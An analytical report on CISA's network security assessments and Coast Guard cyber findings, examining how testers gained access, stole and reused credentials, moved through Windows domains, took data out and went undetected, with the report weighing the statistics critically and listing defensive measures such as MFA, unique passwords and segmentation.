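Multifactor authentication (MFA) requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone doesn't open the account. It is the only defence on CISA's list that applies both to phished passwords and to most other stolen ones.

CISA's advice on multifactor authentication (MFA) has shifted. Its 2020 report recommends MFA for remote management inside the network but does not include it among the defences against initial access, which cover email, malware and patching. The 2021 report puts MFA first in a list that is mostly about accounts and doesn't mention email filtering, even though phishing links accounted for 36% of that year's successes. CISA's infographic for the same year lists eleven mitigations (described as ten) for the leading techniques, and MFA is not among them. The 2023 report covers accounts, email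 and patching, and specifically recommends "phishing-resistant" MFA for remote access.

Phishing-resistant MFA closes a gap in older forms of MFA. If a fake login page asks for the code as well as the password, the user may type both, and the intruder can pass them to the real site before the code expires. In the phishing-resistant form, the user's device or security key holds a secret cryptographic key and signs each login together with the address of the site that asked for it. A fake site has a different address, so even if the user is fooled, it can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept.

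That argument rests on design and is strong for this particular attack, but the assessments themselves provide little evidence for it. At the healthcare organisation, MFA was only one of the reasons the stolen passwords were useless, and the team wasn't allowed to try every way around it. It is also a single case, and it doesn't distinguish phishing-resistant MFA from ordinary MFA. The 2023 analysis doesn't report how many organisations used either form, or how many of the assessors' successes each would have prevented.

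Even when MFA works well, it doesn't protect an old service or a printer that accepts only a password, or a server with an unpatched flaw. Malware that runs after a user has logged in may also be able to use the open session without going through the login check.

### When initial access starts inside the network

The initial access figures are harder to use because a success doesn't always mean that a team came in from the internet. That is a reasonable reading for phishing and public-facing applications, but not for valid accounts.

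CISA states in its 2023 report that valid accounts "can be accessed internal or external to the network", so the successes listed under initial access can include logins made from inside the network. For example, a former employee's account in the central directory may be impossible to use from the internet but easy to use during the week when the team tests from inside.

CISA's treatment of password cracking also suggests that it sometimes uses "initial access" for the first access to an account instead of the first entry to a network. It describes cracking under initial access and reports that it gave access to domain administrator accounts in 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments. But an intruder must get hold of a password hash before cracking it, usually from machines or network traffic inside the organisation, and gaining a domain administrator's account comes close to the end of an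 attack. Elsewhere in the report, CISA writes of "initial access to domain administrator accounts".

The 89% figure is also hard to reconcile with the infographic. The 2023 list for initial access shows at most 31 successes for password cracking, enough for only 22% of the 143 assessments. Either the Coast Guard ran a small share of those assessments or the teams logged most of their cracking under another tactic.

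CISA's explanation of valid accounts changed between 2020 and 2021, when recorded successes with the technique rose sharply. In 2020, with about 6 successes in 37 assessments, the examples were mostly things an outsider could find, such as passwords in web application code and public repositories. In 2021, with about 70 successes in 112 assessments, the examples were old accounts in the directory and default administrator accounts. The 2021 report also describes valid accounts as something intruders may set up after gaining initial access. Part of the increase probably came from teams counting accounts that they first used inside the network. CISA has not confirmed a change in counting, and accounts open to attack may also have become more common as more staff worked from home.

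### How often the teams got in from outside

CISA doesn't publish the fraction of assessments in which a team entered from the internet. The best evidence is from 2019, because that year's figures are rates. Phishing links gave teams initial access in 20 of 44 assessments, so teams entered from the internet in at least 45% of assessments that year.

With only 44 assessments, chance could have moved the figure considerably. The 95% confidence interval is about 32% to 60%, roughly the range of underlying rates that would fit the result if the 44 were a random sample of similar organisations. They weren't, because the organisations had volunteered. The 44 may also not be all of that year's assessments, since CISA's announcement of the infographic refers to an analysis of "44 of its" assessments.

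The 2019 figure is a minimum for the assessed group because assessors may have got into some of the other 24 organisations by another route. The two other initial access rates published for that year are far lower, and they aren't enough to determine the maximum without a complete list of techniques.

In 2021, the one year with a complete list, the teams probably got in from outside without relying on valid accounts in 44% to 59% of the 112 assessments. Techniques other than valid accounts had 66 recorded successes, so they worked in at most 66 assessments (59%), even if each success came from a different one. Phishing links alone worked in 49 assessments (44%) if the teams marked each technique no more than once per assessment, as seems probable. Including outside logins with valid accounts would raise the total by an unknown amount.

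Under the same assumption about counting, phishing links would have worked in 68% of assessments in 2020 and 60% in 2023. Over the four years with usable counts, they would have worked in 180 of 336 assessments, or 54%. The rate varies widely between years, but each year's group of organisations was different and the earlier groups were small.

A rate of about half is therefore a sensible reading of the phishing results, though it could be too low or too high. Organisations choose which tests they want. If any declined the phishing test, they still count in the denominator, and the rate among those that took it was higher. CISA also doesn't explain whether a team could log a phishing success when it collected a password that gave it no access. If it could, some of the successes were like the twelve passwords at the healthcare organisation, and the team was still outside the network when it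 recorded them.

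## From a first foothold to control of the domain

A team that has just broken into a network usually controls only one ordinary account or one machine. To control the domain, it has to collect more credentials, gain higher rights and move to other machines, often several times. CISA's teams did this mostly with real credentials they had found, guessed or copied, and much less often by exploiting programming errors. CISA doesn't publish how often its teams gained control of the domain, but figures from the Coast Guard allow a rough estimate.

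The table shows what share of the recorded successes at each step came from one leading technique. The last column converts the 2023 share into the highest possible rate per assessment.

| Step | Technique | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Highest possible rate, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting credentials | Spoofed name resolution | 19.9% | 17% | 13% | 61% |
| Gaining higher rights | Valid accounts | 47% | 42% | 45% | 71% |
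| Moving between machines | Reused password hashes | 27% | 27% | 27% | 54% |

### Collecting credentials

Windows computers normally find each other by name through a central lookup service. If the lookup fails, perhaps because someone mistyped a name, many of them fall back on an older method and query nearby machines for that name. The older method doesn't check the answer, so the testers' machine can claim the name. The computer then tries to log in to the testers' machine and sends it a hashed form of the user's login data. The testers can crack this or, in some networks, forward it to another machine that accepts it.

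Spoofed name resolution doesn't require the user to do anything unusual, and it works until someone turns off the older name resolution method. Its share of successful credential thefts fell between 2021 and 2023, but the upper bound on the share of assessments in which it succeeded rose from 54% to 61%.

U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's teams used the technique successfully in 72% of their assessments, according to its *2023 Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment*, a yearly report on cyber security in ports and shipping. A map of the year's missions shows 18 assessments, so 72% is 13 of them. The next edition, *Cyber Trends and Insights in the Marine Environment 2024*, gives 33%, or 8 of 24.

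If the underlying rate had been the same in both years, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But the teams tested different organisations each year, which may explain the drop. The Coast Guard also counted 15 uses of this kind of technique in each year, which suggests that in 2024 the teams used it in fewer networks but more often per network.

Credential dumping made up another 14% of the successes in 2023, or about 96 of 693. Windows keeps login data in a machine's memory and on its disk, partly so that users don't have to keep retyping their passwords. Anyone with administrator rights can usually read this data, including data left by other people who have logged in to the machine. The CISA infographic also lists finding passwords that people had saved in ordinary files, which an intruder may be able to read without any special rights.

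Many of the passwords the teams collect are hashed, so the teams try to crack them. In 2023, the Coast Guard's teams captured over 17,000 hashes and cracked 60.1% of them in less than a week. The organisations' minimum password length averaged only seven characters. Of the cracked passwords, 97.1% mixed at least three kinds of character, such as capitals and digits, so following the usual complexity rules had not protected them.

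U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command concludes that a password's length matters more than its complexity, and notes that 91.4% of the cracked passwords had 12 characters or fewer. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if about 90% of all the captured passwords were that short, they would make up about 90% of the cracked ones even if length made no difference. A better argument is that each extra character multiplies the number of possible passwords.

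In 2024, the teams cracked 46% of another 17,000 hashes, using open-source software and hardware that anyone can buy. The U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command report treats the fall from 60% in 2023 as a sign of better defences. However, the 2024 figure covers the first 96 hours and the 2023 figure covers up to a week, so the shorter time may explain part of the fall.

### Gaining higher rights

An ordinary account can read its owner's files and little else. A local administrator has full rights over only one machine. CISA records gaining local administrator rights under privilege escalation, alongside domain-level gains, so a success in that category may mean that a team took over a single laptop.

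Valid accounts made up more than 40% of these successes in each of the three years. In these cases, the team found a second account with more rights than the first and logged in with it. CISA mentions administrator passwords that developers wrote into software, default passwords, and passwords the team recovered from hashes. It adds that the team often used the same administrator account to get in, keep a foothold and escalate. In some of the 101 successes in 2023, the team may therefore have gained no additional rights, because the first account it obtained already had the rights it needed.

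Default passwords are common enough to make this route easy. The Coast Guard's teams found them in use at 17 of the 18 organisations they tested in 2023 (94.4%) and 17 of 24 in 2024 (71%). These figures only measure how often default passwords were present, not how much access they gave, which can range from a printer's settings page to an administrator's account on a server.

The second most common technique in 2023 was process injection, with 18% of the successes. A program runs with the rights of whoever started it, so an intruder who inserts code into a program that an administrator is running can use the administrator's rights. Exploiting a programming error to gain rights was much rarer, with at most 8.41% of the successes.

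Patching software therefore prevents only a small part of this step. It still matters, because in 61% of its 2023 assessments the Coast Guard found flaws that criminals were known to exploit, and these flaws were more than five years old on average. The teams may have had little use for the flaws once they had a password.

### Moving between machines

Reusing password hashes was the most common way to move between machines, accounting for 27% of recorded successes in each of the three years. The intruder doesn't need to crack the hash, so even a 30-character password gives no protection against this technique.

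Reused tickets accounted for another 17% in 2023. After a user logs in, Windows issues tickets that other machines accept as proof of identity for a limited time. An intruder who copies a ticket can use it until it expires. Hashes and tickets together account for about 127 of the 290 recorded moves, or 44%.

Most of the other moves used features that administrators rely on every day, such as remote desktops and shared folders. CISA's one entry for exploiting flaws in remote services accounted for at most 12.76% of the successes.

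The Coast Guard's 13 example attack paths fit the same pattern. Nine include cracking a password and seven include spoofing name resolution, but only one has a step labelled as exploitation. The 2023 and 2024 reports print the same 13 paths, so the paths are better read as illustrations than as a record of either year.

### Why one weak credential goes so far

CISA observes that an intruder "can do a lot with a small number of credentials accessed early on". This is because each machine an intruder controls may hold the credentials for several others.

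Suppose an organisation has 100 Windows machines. Each has its own local administrator account, separate from the accounts in the central directory, and the IT staff have given all 100 accounts the same password to save time. A domain administrator recently logged in to two of the machines to repair them and left login data on both.

An intruder now gains administrator rights on one machine, chosen at random. The chance that it is one of the two holding the domain administrator's login data is only 2%. But the intruder can copy the local administrator's hash and use it to log in to the other 99 machines, and so is almost certain to reach one of those two eventually, even if nobody makes a new mistake.

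Such reuse is common. In 2023, 41.1% of the organisations that the Coast Guard tested reused administrator passwords across accounts. (This fits 7 of 17, so one organisation's data may be missing.)

An intruder who becomes a domain administrator can quickly copy the domain controllers' database, which holds the password hashes of everyone in the domain. With that copy, the intruder can pose as any user and keep cracking the hashes elsewhere after the organisation has noticed the break-in. Evicting the intruder then means changing every password in the domain.

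### How often the teams took control of the domain

None of CISA's analyses for fiscal years 2021 to 2023 gives an overall rate of domain-level control, and there doesn't appear to be a published rate for 2019 or 2020 either. Multiplying the published shares for the separate steps would not give the overall rate.

The Coast Guard's own report says its teams cracked password hashes in 89% of assessments. When they cracked a domain administrator's password, they used that account, but the report does not say how often this happened. CISA gives 89% as the rate for cracking domain administrators' passwords in these assessments, which is more than the Coast Guard's report claims, so the figure cannot be used as the missing rate.

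The 89% corresponds to 16 of 18 assessments, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 97%, but it mostly measures whether a team captured any hashes. The teams captured more than 900 per assessment on average and cracked 60% of them. At that success rate, a team with ten hashes would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of cracking none. Many of the cracked passwords must have belonged to ordinary staff, whose accounts don't control anything important.

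The figure for spoofed name resolution is more useful. The technique worked in 13 of the 18 assessments, and U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command adds that "in most cases" the captured credentials included a domain administrator's. If "most" means more than half of the 13 assessments, the teams captured these in at least 7 of the 18, or 39%. With so few assessments, the confidence interval runs from about 20% to 61%.

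The rate of domain-level control could be higher than 39%, since that figure counts only one of the routes open to the teams. It could also be lower, because a team can't use a captured hash unless it can crack or forward it. Somewhere between 40% and 90% seems a fair guess for the Coast Guard's 2023 assessments. Applying even this wide range to CISA's much larger set would be risky, because that set includes federal agencies and many organisations outside shipping. The Coast Guard's figures also cover the calendar year, which overlaps with fiscal year 2023 for only nine months.

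The 89% can fit with the few successes for password cracking under initial access in the 2023 infographic because there were only 18 Coast Guard assessments, and 89% of 18 is 16.

But the Coast Guard evidently counted some techniques more than once in the same assessment. Its table of techniques for 2023 lists password cracking 30 times and valid accounts 23 times, more than the number of assessments. If CISA pooled these counts unchanged, some of the highest possible rates in the table at the start of this section are higher than the actual rates.

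The evidence for ports and shipping is more recent than for the other sectors. *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report* (Sivesind, 2026) describes the fifth edition of the series, which draws on 42 operations by Coast Guard teams.

### Four routes through one organisation

CISA's January 2023 test of a healthcare organisation is the best-documented case of the whole sequence. The team reached domain-level control by four separate routes. CISA describes the organisation as large and running its software on its own premises, so the case doesn't show how a mainly cloud-based organisation would have fared.

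The weaknesses the team used belong to different steps. The team had no account at the start of the internal week, so it first needed a credential. Weak passwords, the printer's factory password and the old network services can provide one. The unpatched server could give control of a machine without any password.

The badly configured certificate service was in one respect the most serious of these weaknesses, because it let an attacker skip most of the usual steps. A digital certificate can prove a user's identity in place of a password, so an ordinary user who obtained an administrator's certificate could go from the lowest level of access to the highest without moving through other machines. The organisation could have prevented this by restricting who could request such certificates, but not by setting a unique password on every machine.

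Each of the four routes was enough by itself, so an organisation that closed three would still lose its domain to an intruder who found the fourth. Severity ratings are an imperfect guide to what to repair first. CISA rated one of the five findings behind the takeover only medium, so an organisation that repaired just the high-severity ones might leave part of a route open.

When it announced the results, CISA (2023) said its recommendations would "reduce the likelihood of domain compromise". This aim is sensible for an organisation whose outer defences had held for a week, because it is based on the assumption that someone will eventually get past them.

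### What breaks the chain

Three measures act directly on the way credentials spread, and the example of the 100 machines shows how each one works:

- **Unique passwords.** If every machine has a different local administrator password, the hash from the first machine opens no others. The intruder's chance of finding the domain administrator's login data stays at 2%.
- **Separate administrator accounts.** If domain administrators use their powerful accounts only on the domain controllers, and lesser accounts for repairs, they leave nothing valuable on the 100 machines. The intruder can search all of them and find no domain administrator's login data.
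- **Network segmentation.** This means dividing the network into parts and allowing only the necessary traffic between them. If the 100 machines form ten isolated groups of ten, the intruder can search one group, and the chance of finding the login data is about 19%, even if every machine has the same password.

Separate accounts help the most in this example, but one administrator who takes a shortcut can undo the benefit. Segmentation depends less on people's daily habits, though a stolen domain administrator's account still works wherever the organisation allows traffic through. CISA recommends all three measures, and combining them makes sense because they fail for different reasons.

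Other measures reduce the number of credentials attackers can obtain. Longer passwords are harder to crack, and switching off the older name lookup prevents the spoofing described above. Better password policies were the most common recommendation in the Coast Guard's reports every year from 2021 to 2024.

CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) reached similar conclusions in October 2023, when they published a list of the ten most common misconfigurations their teams had found while testing networks, searching them for intruders and responding to incidents. The list includes default settings, poor separation of user and administrator privileges, missing network segmentation and careless handling of credentials. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command considers the list very similar to its own findings and infers that the same weaknesses exist across all US critical infrastructure. The agreement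 is evidence, but the agencies' testers use much the same methods and would tend to find the same things.

Direct evidence that the measures work is harder to find, because none of the published results compares organisations that had them with organisations that didn't. The best evidence on segmentation comes from operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as cranes and valves. Organisations are supposed to keep these computers separate from their office networks. In 2023, the Coast Guard's teams used spoofed name resolution to reach 42% of the operational networks they were allowed to test.

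A year later, more than half of the organisations with such networks misunderstood how well they had separated them. They believed that the equipment couldn't reach the internet, or that it couldn't be reached from the office network, and in most cases testing showed that they were wrong. An organisation's own network diagram is therefore poor evidence that its segmentation works.

Real segmentation can limit the damage considerably. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command describes a 2024 incident in which criminals guessed the weak password of a VPN account, moved through a shipping company's office network and encrypted its files for ransom. They also encrypted shipboard servers, which were connected to the same network. The systems that operated the ships were in a separate segment, and the ships kept running.

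Six months after assessments in the first half of 2024, organisations told the Coast Guard that they had fully fixed 61% of the findings and partly fixed another 35%. Answering was voluntary and fewer organisations answered than in earlier years, so the figures probably overstate how much the whole group had fixed. One organisation that the Coast Guard tested in 2023 only partly fixed serious findings, including reused administrator passwords, accounts with too many rights and weak segmentation. In 2024, criminals used some of these weaknesses to spread ransomware through its network.

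## Reaching data, taking it out and being detected

CISA's teams found sensitive data mostly on shared network drives and on machines they had taken over. They usually took it out through the connection they were using to control those machines. The teams were not trying to take large amounts, so the results show that data could be taken out, but not that a large transfer would have gone unnoticed. The yearly analyses give no detection rate. CISA has published separate accounts of a few red team exercises that tested detection, and in one the defenders noticed nothing.

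The table shows the leading techniques for both steps. The highest possible rates are based on reconstructed counts, but the 2022 figures are too heavily rounded to reconstruct counts from them.

| Technique | Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from shared network drives | Percentage of collection successes | 33.1% | 33% | 41.83% |
| | Highest possible rate | 40% | – | 61% |
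| Data from local systems | Percentage of collection successes | 28.7% | about 29% | 28.85% |
| | Highest possible rate | 35% | – | 42% |
| Exfiltration over the existing command channel | Percentage of exfiltration successes | 65.6% | 71% | 41.46% |
| | Highest possible rate | 36% | – | 36% |

### Where the teams found data

ATT&CK calls this step collection. The percentages in CISA's 2021 infographic are consistent with a total of 136 successes, assuming the last entry, printed as 0.5%, should be 0.7%. The 2023 percentages are consistent with 208. These totals work out to 1.2 successes per assessment in 2021 and 1.5 in 2023.

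A shared drive is a set of folders that staff can open over the network. The teams recorded taking data from shared drives 45 times in 2021 and 87 times in 2023. If they recorded this once per assessment, it happened in 40% of the 2021 assessments and 61% of the 2023 ones. Organisations may have protected their drives less well in 2023, but fuller record-keeping could explain part of the rise, as it could for initial access.

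CISA blames badly configured permissions, which let people open folders they have no need to see. That can't be the whole explanation, because a team with domain-level control can open most shared drives even when permissions are set carefully. The figures don't separate the two cases, though the first calls for reviewing who can open what and the second for protecting administrators' accounts. Protecting those accounts doesn't protect everything, since the team at the healthcare organisation reached sensitive information by a separate route.

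Data from local systems means files and databases stored on the machine the team controls. Its share of the successes hardly changed, though the highest possible rate rose from 35% to 42%.

In 2021, the next two techniques were recording what users typed and capturing what was on their screens, which together made up 32 of the 136 successes. These techniques can let an intruder see data in systems the intruder cannot open. In 2023, no technique outside the top two had more than 14 successes.

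None of these counts measures how valuable the data was. A team can record the same success for a folder of staff telephone numbers as for an organisation's most closely guarded files.

In its 2021 report, CISA conceded that data collection "cannot be directly remediated". Intruders open folders and query databases with the same functions that staff use, which an organisation can't switch off. CISA therefore advised organisations to strengthen defences at other steps and watch for unusual access.

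CISA's 2023 report also recommends encrypting data in storage and in transit, and suggests a programme to classify sensitive data. Encryption in storage works well against someone who steals a disk, but much less well against someone who logs in with an account that has permission to read the file, because the system decrypts the file for that account. CISA found the use of valid accounts to be the most prominent technique across the 2023 assessments, so encryption would have helped mainly where the organisation kept the keys out of reach of the stolen accounts.

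### How the data left

Most of the recorded exfiltration in 2021 went over the command-and-control channel that the team was already using. CISA explains that its teams therefore didn't have to open a second connection, which might have alerted the defenders. A defender who finds and cuts the shared channel stops both the instructions and the theft.

The reconstructed counts don't support reading the drop from 71% in 2022 to 41% in 2023 as a large change in method or a success for the defenders.

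The smallest exfiltration entry for 2021 is 1.6%. If it represents one success, there were 61 to 64 exfiltration successes in total, and only 61 also produces the 3.3% entry. On the same assumption, the smallest entry for 2023, 0.81%, implies a total of 123 or 124, and only 123 produces the 41.46% entry. Exfiltration over the existing channel therefore accounts for 40 successes in 112 assessments in 2021 and 51 in 143 in 2023, or 36% in both years. Its share of exfiltration successes fell because successes with other techniques rose from 21 to 72.

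Many of those other entries describe how a team prepared the data, for example by compressing or encrypting it, and not how the data travelled. One transfer can produce several records, so 123 records doesn't mean 123 thefts. It is still possible to put limits on how often the teams took data out:

- In 2021, exfiltration appeared in at most 61 of the 112 assessments (54%). Leaving out the entries for preparation lowers this to 53 (47%), on the assumption that the teams also logged how the prepared data travelled.
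- In 2023, the limit is 123 of 143 assessments (86%), or about 70% without the entries for preparation.
- If the teams marked each technique once per assessment, they took data out over the existing channel in 36% of assessments in both years, so the overall rate was at least that high.

So at least 51 of the 2021 assessments have no recorded exfiltration. CISA doesn't say whether the team tried and failed, ran out of time, or never tried because the organisation hadn't asked for that test, so these assessments shouldn't be counted as successes for the defenders.

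Control channels connect through ports, which are numbers that identify the service a network connection is for. Web browsing, for example, uses a few standard ones. CISA's leading technique for these channels also changed, from unusual ports in 2021, with 15% of the successes, to common ports in 2023, with 19%, partly because CISA stopped splitting common ports into two lines. Its 2021 infographic listed them separately at 8.9% and 6.9%. Combined, they made up 32 of the 202 successes that year, so they were already about as frequent as unusual ports, which had 31.

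### What a small transfer shows

CISA notes in its 2023 report that assessments "do not ultimately want to exfiltrate vast amounts of data". This is sensible, because testers have no use for the data and holding it would create a new risk, but it limits what can be learned from the exfiltration figures.

When an assessor succeeds in copying a small document out of a network, the test shows that the connection was open, but it provides almost no evidence about whether anyone would notice a transfer as large as a set of model weights. At 100 megabits per second, a 5-megabyte document would take less than half a second to copy and would be hard to pick out from ordinary traffic. Copying 5 terabytes, a million times as much, would take more than four and a half days at the same speed. During that time, defenders could notice the volume of traffic, the unfamiliar destination or a slow network.

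The rule can also make an organisation look safer than it is. CISA says real intruders can tailor their methods at this stage more than its teams do. An intruder with months to work could send the data out slowly enough to resemble normal use.

The timing of detection matters more for data theft than for most other attacks. CISA observed in both 2021 and 2023 that an intruder keeps stolen data even if the organisation discovers the break-in and ends it. Detection after all the data has left is too late to prevent the theft, though it may help the organisation limit the consequences.

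### Why the yearly analyses give no detection rate

The infographics list successful uses of defence evasion techniques, which ATT&CK classifies as ways of avoiding notice. There were 288 in 2021 and 820 in 2023. These counts don't measure detection, because they don't show whether a security tool raised an alert, whether anyone read it, or how long that took.

Valid accounts is the leading entry in both years, and CISA probably copied its count from a single tally for the technique. CISA could therefore have counted a team's login with a stolen password as a success under defence evasion even if security staff spotted the login an hour later.

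CISA's 2021 report states that valid accounts let its teams go unnoticed "for extend periods of time". It doesn't give the number of assessments in which this happened or how long the teams went unnoticed, and the testing in an RVA lasts only two weeks. Some of the organisation's staff also know that a test is under way. If the security team is among them, it may see an alert, assume that the assessors caused it and do nothing, which would make a competent team appear to have missed the intrusion.

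An RVA can include an evaluation of detection and response, so CISA presumably has some of the relevant data. To provide a detection rate, it would have to publish how many organisations took that test and how many of their defenders raised the alarm before CISA's team reached its goal.

### What the red team exercises found

A red team assessment tests detection directly. OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* describes two phases, in which the team first tries to stay hidden and then tries to provoke a response with what CISA calls "measurable events".

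CISA has published advisories, meaning public warnings with technical detail, on individual exercises. Three of them appeared between February 2023 and November 2024.

| Advisory | Organisation tested | Main result or lesson |
|---|---|---|
| AA23-059A, February 2023 | Large critical infrastructure organisation with several sites, tested in 2022 | The team got close to the most sensitive systems, and the defenders detected nothing |
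| AA24-193A, July 2024 | Federal civilian agency, tested in early 2023 | Organisations need several layers of defence |
| AA24-326A, November 2024 | Critical infrastructure organisation | The team took over the domain and sensitive business systems |

The 2022 exercise provides the clearest evidence on detection. According to the American Hospital Association's *Cybersecurity Advisory* (2023), which reprints CISA's summary, the team gained lasting access and moved between the organisation's separate sites. It was trying to reach "sensitive business systems", CISA's term for the systems that matter most to an organisation, but it only got into systems next to them.

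MFA prompts kept the team out of one target. The team had a plan for another that CISA considered viable, but the assessment ended before the team could carry it out. At the first target, a defence inside the network worked after everything in front of it had failed. The second is much weaker evidence of effective defences, because the deadline protected the target and a real intruder wouldn't have had one. Still, the plan could have failed, so the second target shouldn't be counted as lost.

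According to CISA (2023), the defenders never detected the team, even when it tried to provoke a response. The team's skill may explain why they missed it while it was hiding. Their failure to notice it when it was trying to attract attention is more worrying, because the fault is then much more likely to lie with their monitoring. CISA nevertheless described the organisation as having a "mature cyber posture", so good security in other respects evidently didn't ensure that anyone would notice an intruder.

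The team never got into the sensitive systems, so the exercise can't show whether the defenders would have noticed a large transfer out of them.

The exercise at the federal agency was of a type that CISA calls SILENTSHIELD. CISA (2024) put the lesson, "the Necessity of Defense-in-Depth", in the advisory's title. Defence in depth means arranging several protections so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. Suppose an organisation has three protections and each fails against one intruder in five. If they fail independently, one intruder in 125 gets past all three. But if one stolen administrator account opens all three, they fail together and one in five gets through. The protections therefore have to depend on different things. The MFA prompt in the 2022 exercise worked because it required something other than the access the team already had.

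In the third exercise the team got further. According to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-326A)* (2024), the team exploited an internet-facing web server, then crossed the "demilitarised zone", a buffer for such servers between the internet and the internal network. It then took over the domain and sensitive business systems. CISA's account of how the team reached those systems includes administrators' workstations and the office computers of the people who run the infrastructure. These computers are worth protecting as carefully as the sensitive systems, because the people who use them can already log in to those systems.

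Three selected cases are not enough to estimate how often organisations detect a team like CISA's. At least two of the organisations asked for the test, which suggests that they took security seriously, but they may also have suspected a problem. CISA then chose which exercises to publish, and an exercise that the defenders won early would offer fewer lessons. Even a random sample of three would prove little, because if half of all organisations could detect such a team, three picked at random would all miss it one time in eight. The 2022 case does establish that an organisation CISA thought well of can miss such a team completely.

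### What CISA advises on detection

CISA's advice has moved from recognising known attacks towards recognising unusual behaviour. In 2021, it recommended tools that compare network traffic with the signatures of known malware. These tools have little to match when an intruder logs in with a real password and uses programs built into Windows, as the assessors often did.

After the 2022 exercise, CISA advised organisations to establish a baseline of normal network activity and tune their tools to detect departures from it. The tools can then flag an account that suddenly opens hundreds of folders at another site, even though each login is valid. Tuning matters because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If an organisation has 10,000 logins a day, one of them an intruder's, and its tool wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones, security staff get about 100 false alarms a day and at most one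 real one, and they may stop reading the alerts.

Decoy files, which CISA recommended in 2021, largely avoid this problem. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so nearly every alert deserves attention. Decoys don't help against an intruder who knows where the real data is and goes straight to it.

Both approaches depend on logs. The 2023 report recommends collecting logs centrally and storing them securely, which matters because an intruder with administrator rights on a machine may be able to alter the logs kept there. CISA wants organisations to monitor logs of both data access and network traffic so that they can connect an unusual file access with an unusual transfer. It also lists yearly backups among the remedies for exfiltration. Backups help if an intruder destroys data, but they don't stop the intruder from taking a copy.

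Logs only help if someone acts on them. In AHA's reprint, CISA advises running regular tests within the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. An organisation can do this without a red team by staging a harmless event that should trigger an alarm and timing the response.

Limits on outgoing traffic can stop a transfer that nobody has recognised as an attack. CISA advised organisations in 2021 to allow only the outgoing protocols they need, to send all internet traffic through a point where they can decrypt and inspect it, and to use data loss prevention tools, which look for sensitive data leaving the network. Closing only unusual ports would miss many attackers' control channels, because common ports were the leading technique for such channels in 2023 and may have worked in as many as 52% of assessments. Allowing traffic only to approved destinations is much stricter.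 This is hard to do on office computers, whose users visit new websites every day, but easier on a server that stores sensitive data, which may need to contact only a few other machines.

In its 2023 report, CISA goes further for internet-facing servers and recommends blocking every outbound connection from them. A web server can still answer visitors, because they start those connections, but it can't start a connection to an intruder's machine.

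## How the assessments compare with real intrusions

CISA's teams and real intruders both rely heavily on valid credentials, but they tend to get in by different routes. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant traced to a starting point in 2025 began with a software flaw. In CISA's 2022 assessments, flaws in internet-facing applications made up about 1% of the recorded ways in. Some of this gap comes from the rules assessors follow, but more of it probably exists because intruders can choose victims who have a flaw they know how to exploit.

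### Who is in the sample

CISA chose the tested organisations from those that asked for an assessment, and it isn't clear whether this selection raised or lowered the success rates. An organisation with a good security team is more likely to know about the service and want a test, which would lower the rates. An organisation that has just had a security scare, or can't afford a private tester, may also ask, which would raise them. The effect of CISA's own choice is also unclear, because the organisations it considers most important may have stronger defences than others or just more to defend.

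The mix of organisations also changes from year to year. CISA notes that the number of assessments differs between the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and it doesn't publish results by sector. For example, assessors might get into 80% of local governments and 40% of federal agencies every year. If local governments grew from a quarter of the sample to three quarters, the overall rate would rise from 50% to 70% with no change in anyone's security.

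CISA warns against treating the data as "a rigorous statistical representation" of the organisations in these sectors. On its page for the series, it gives the limited sample size as the reason. If the 143 organisations tested in 2023 were a random sample, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 16 points for the 37 organisations tested in 2020. But the organisations volunteered, which could shift the rate by more than 8 points, and testing more volunteers wouldn't correct that.

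### How assessors differ from intruders

The table shows how each feature of the assessments probably affects the success rates, compared with what a capable outsider would achieve against a typical US organisation.

| Feature | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations volunteer and CISA selects | Unknown | Both careful and worried organisations ask for tests |
| Uneven mix of sectors | Unknown | The mix changes each year, and CISA publishes no results by sector |
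| The organisation agrees which systems to test | Down | Weak systems may be out of bounds |
| Assessors avoid disruption and, where they can, malware | Down | Some working attacks are too risky to use |
| Testing against known threats | Down | Intruders may hold flaws that nobody else knows about |
| One week of testing from outside | Down | Intruders can wait for an opportunity |
| One week of testing from inside | Up | The team doesn't have to break in first |
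| Permission to be there | Up | An alarm costs the team little |

These effects don't cancel out in any known way. Most of the features that lower the rates mainly affect getting in, so the assessments probably understate how often a determined outsider would do so. The features that raise the rates mainly affect what happens afterwards, so the assessments may overstate how easily an intruder would move around unnoticed.

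The rules also affect the mix of techniques. CISA says its teams look for "the easiest and most opportunistic means" of getting in. This makes sense for a test meant to produce a list of repairs, but it leads teams to use easy techniques in place of harder ones. CISA also says the teams "do not directly emulate an adversary", meaning they don't copy the methods and pace of a particular group. A high success rate therefore shows that a weakness is common, but it isn't an estimate of how often any real group would succeed.

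Time is probably the largest difference. Mandiant measures "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, about as long as an RVA. For espionage it was 122 days, more than 17 times the week that assessors spend inside. About 12% of all the intrusions lasted longer than six months.

These figures understate the time that intruders have, because they leave out preparation before the break-in and intrusions that nobody has discovered. Assessors rarely have time to wait for an administrator to log in to a machine they already control, or for someone to find a new flaw in a product the organisation uses, but a patient intruder can wait for either.

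Intruders have to worry about being caught. In Mandiant's cases, 52% of the victims discovered the intrusion themselves. Outsiders such as the police or security companies told another 34%, and the attackers told the remaining 14%, typically with a ransom note. An intruder who is caught may lose months of work, so a technique that is likely to raise an alarm may not be worth using even if it works. Assessors have much less reason to avoid such techniques.

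### What the incident data count

Mandiant's figures come from over 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks in 2025. Its percentages for initial access cover only the investigations in which it identified how the intruder got in, and it counts one method per investigation. It counts an "exploit" when the intruder used a flaw with a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of software flaws.

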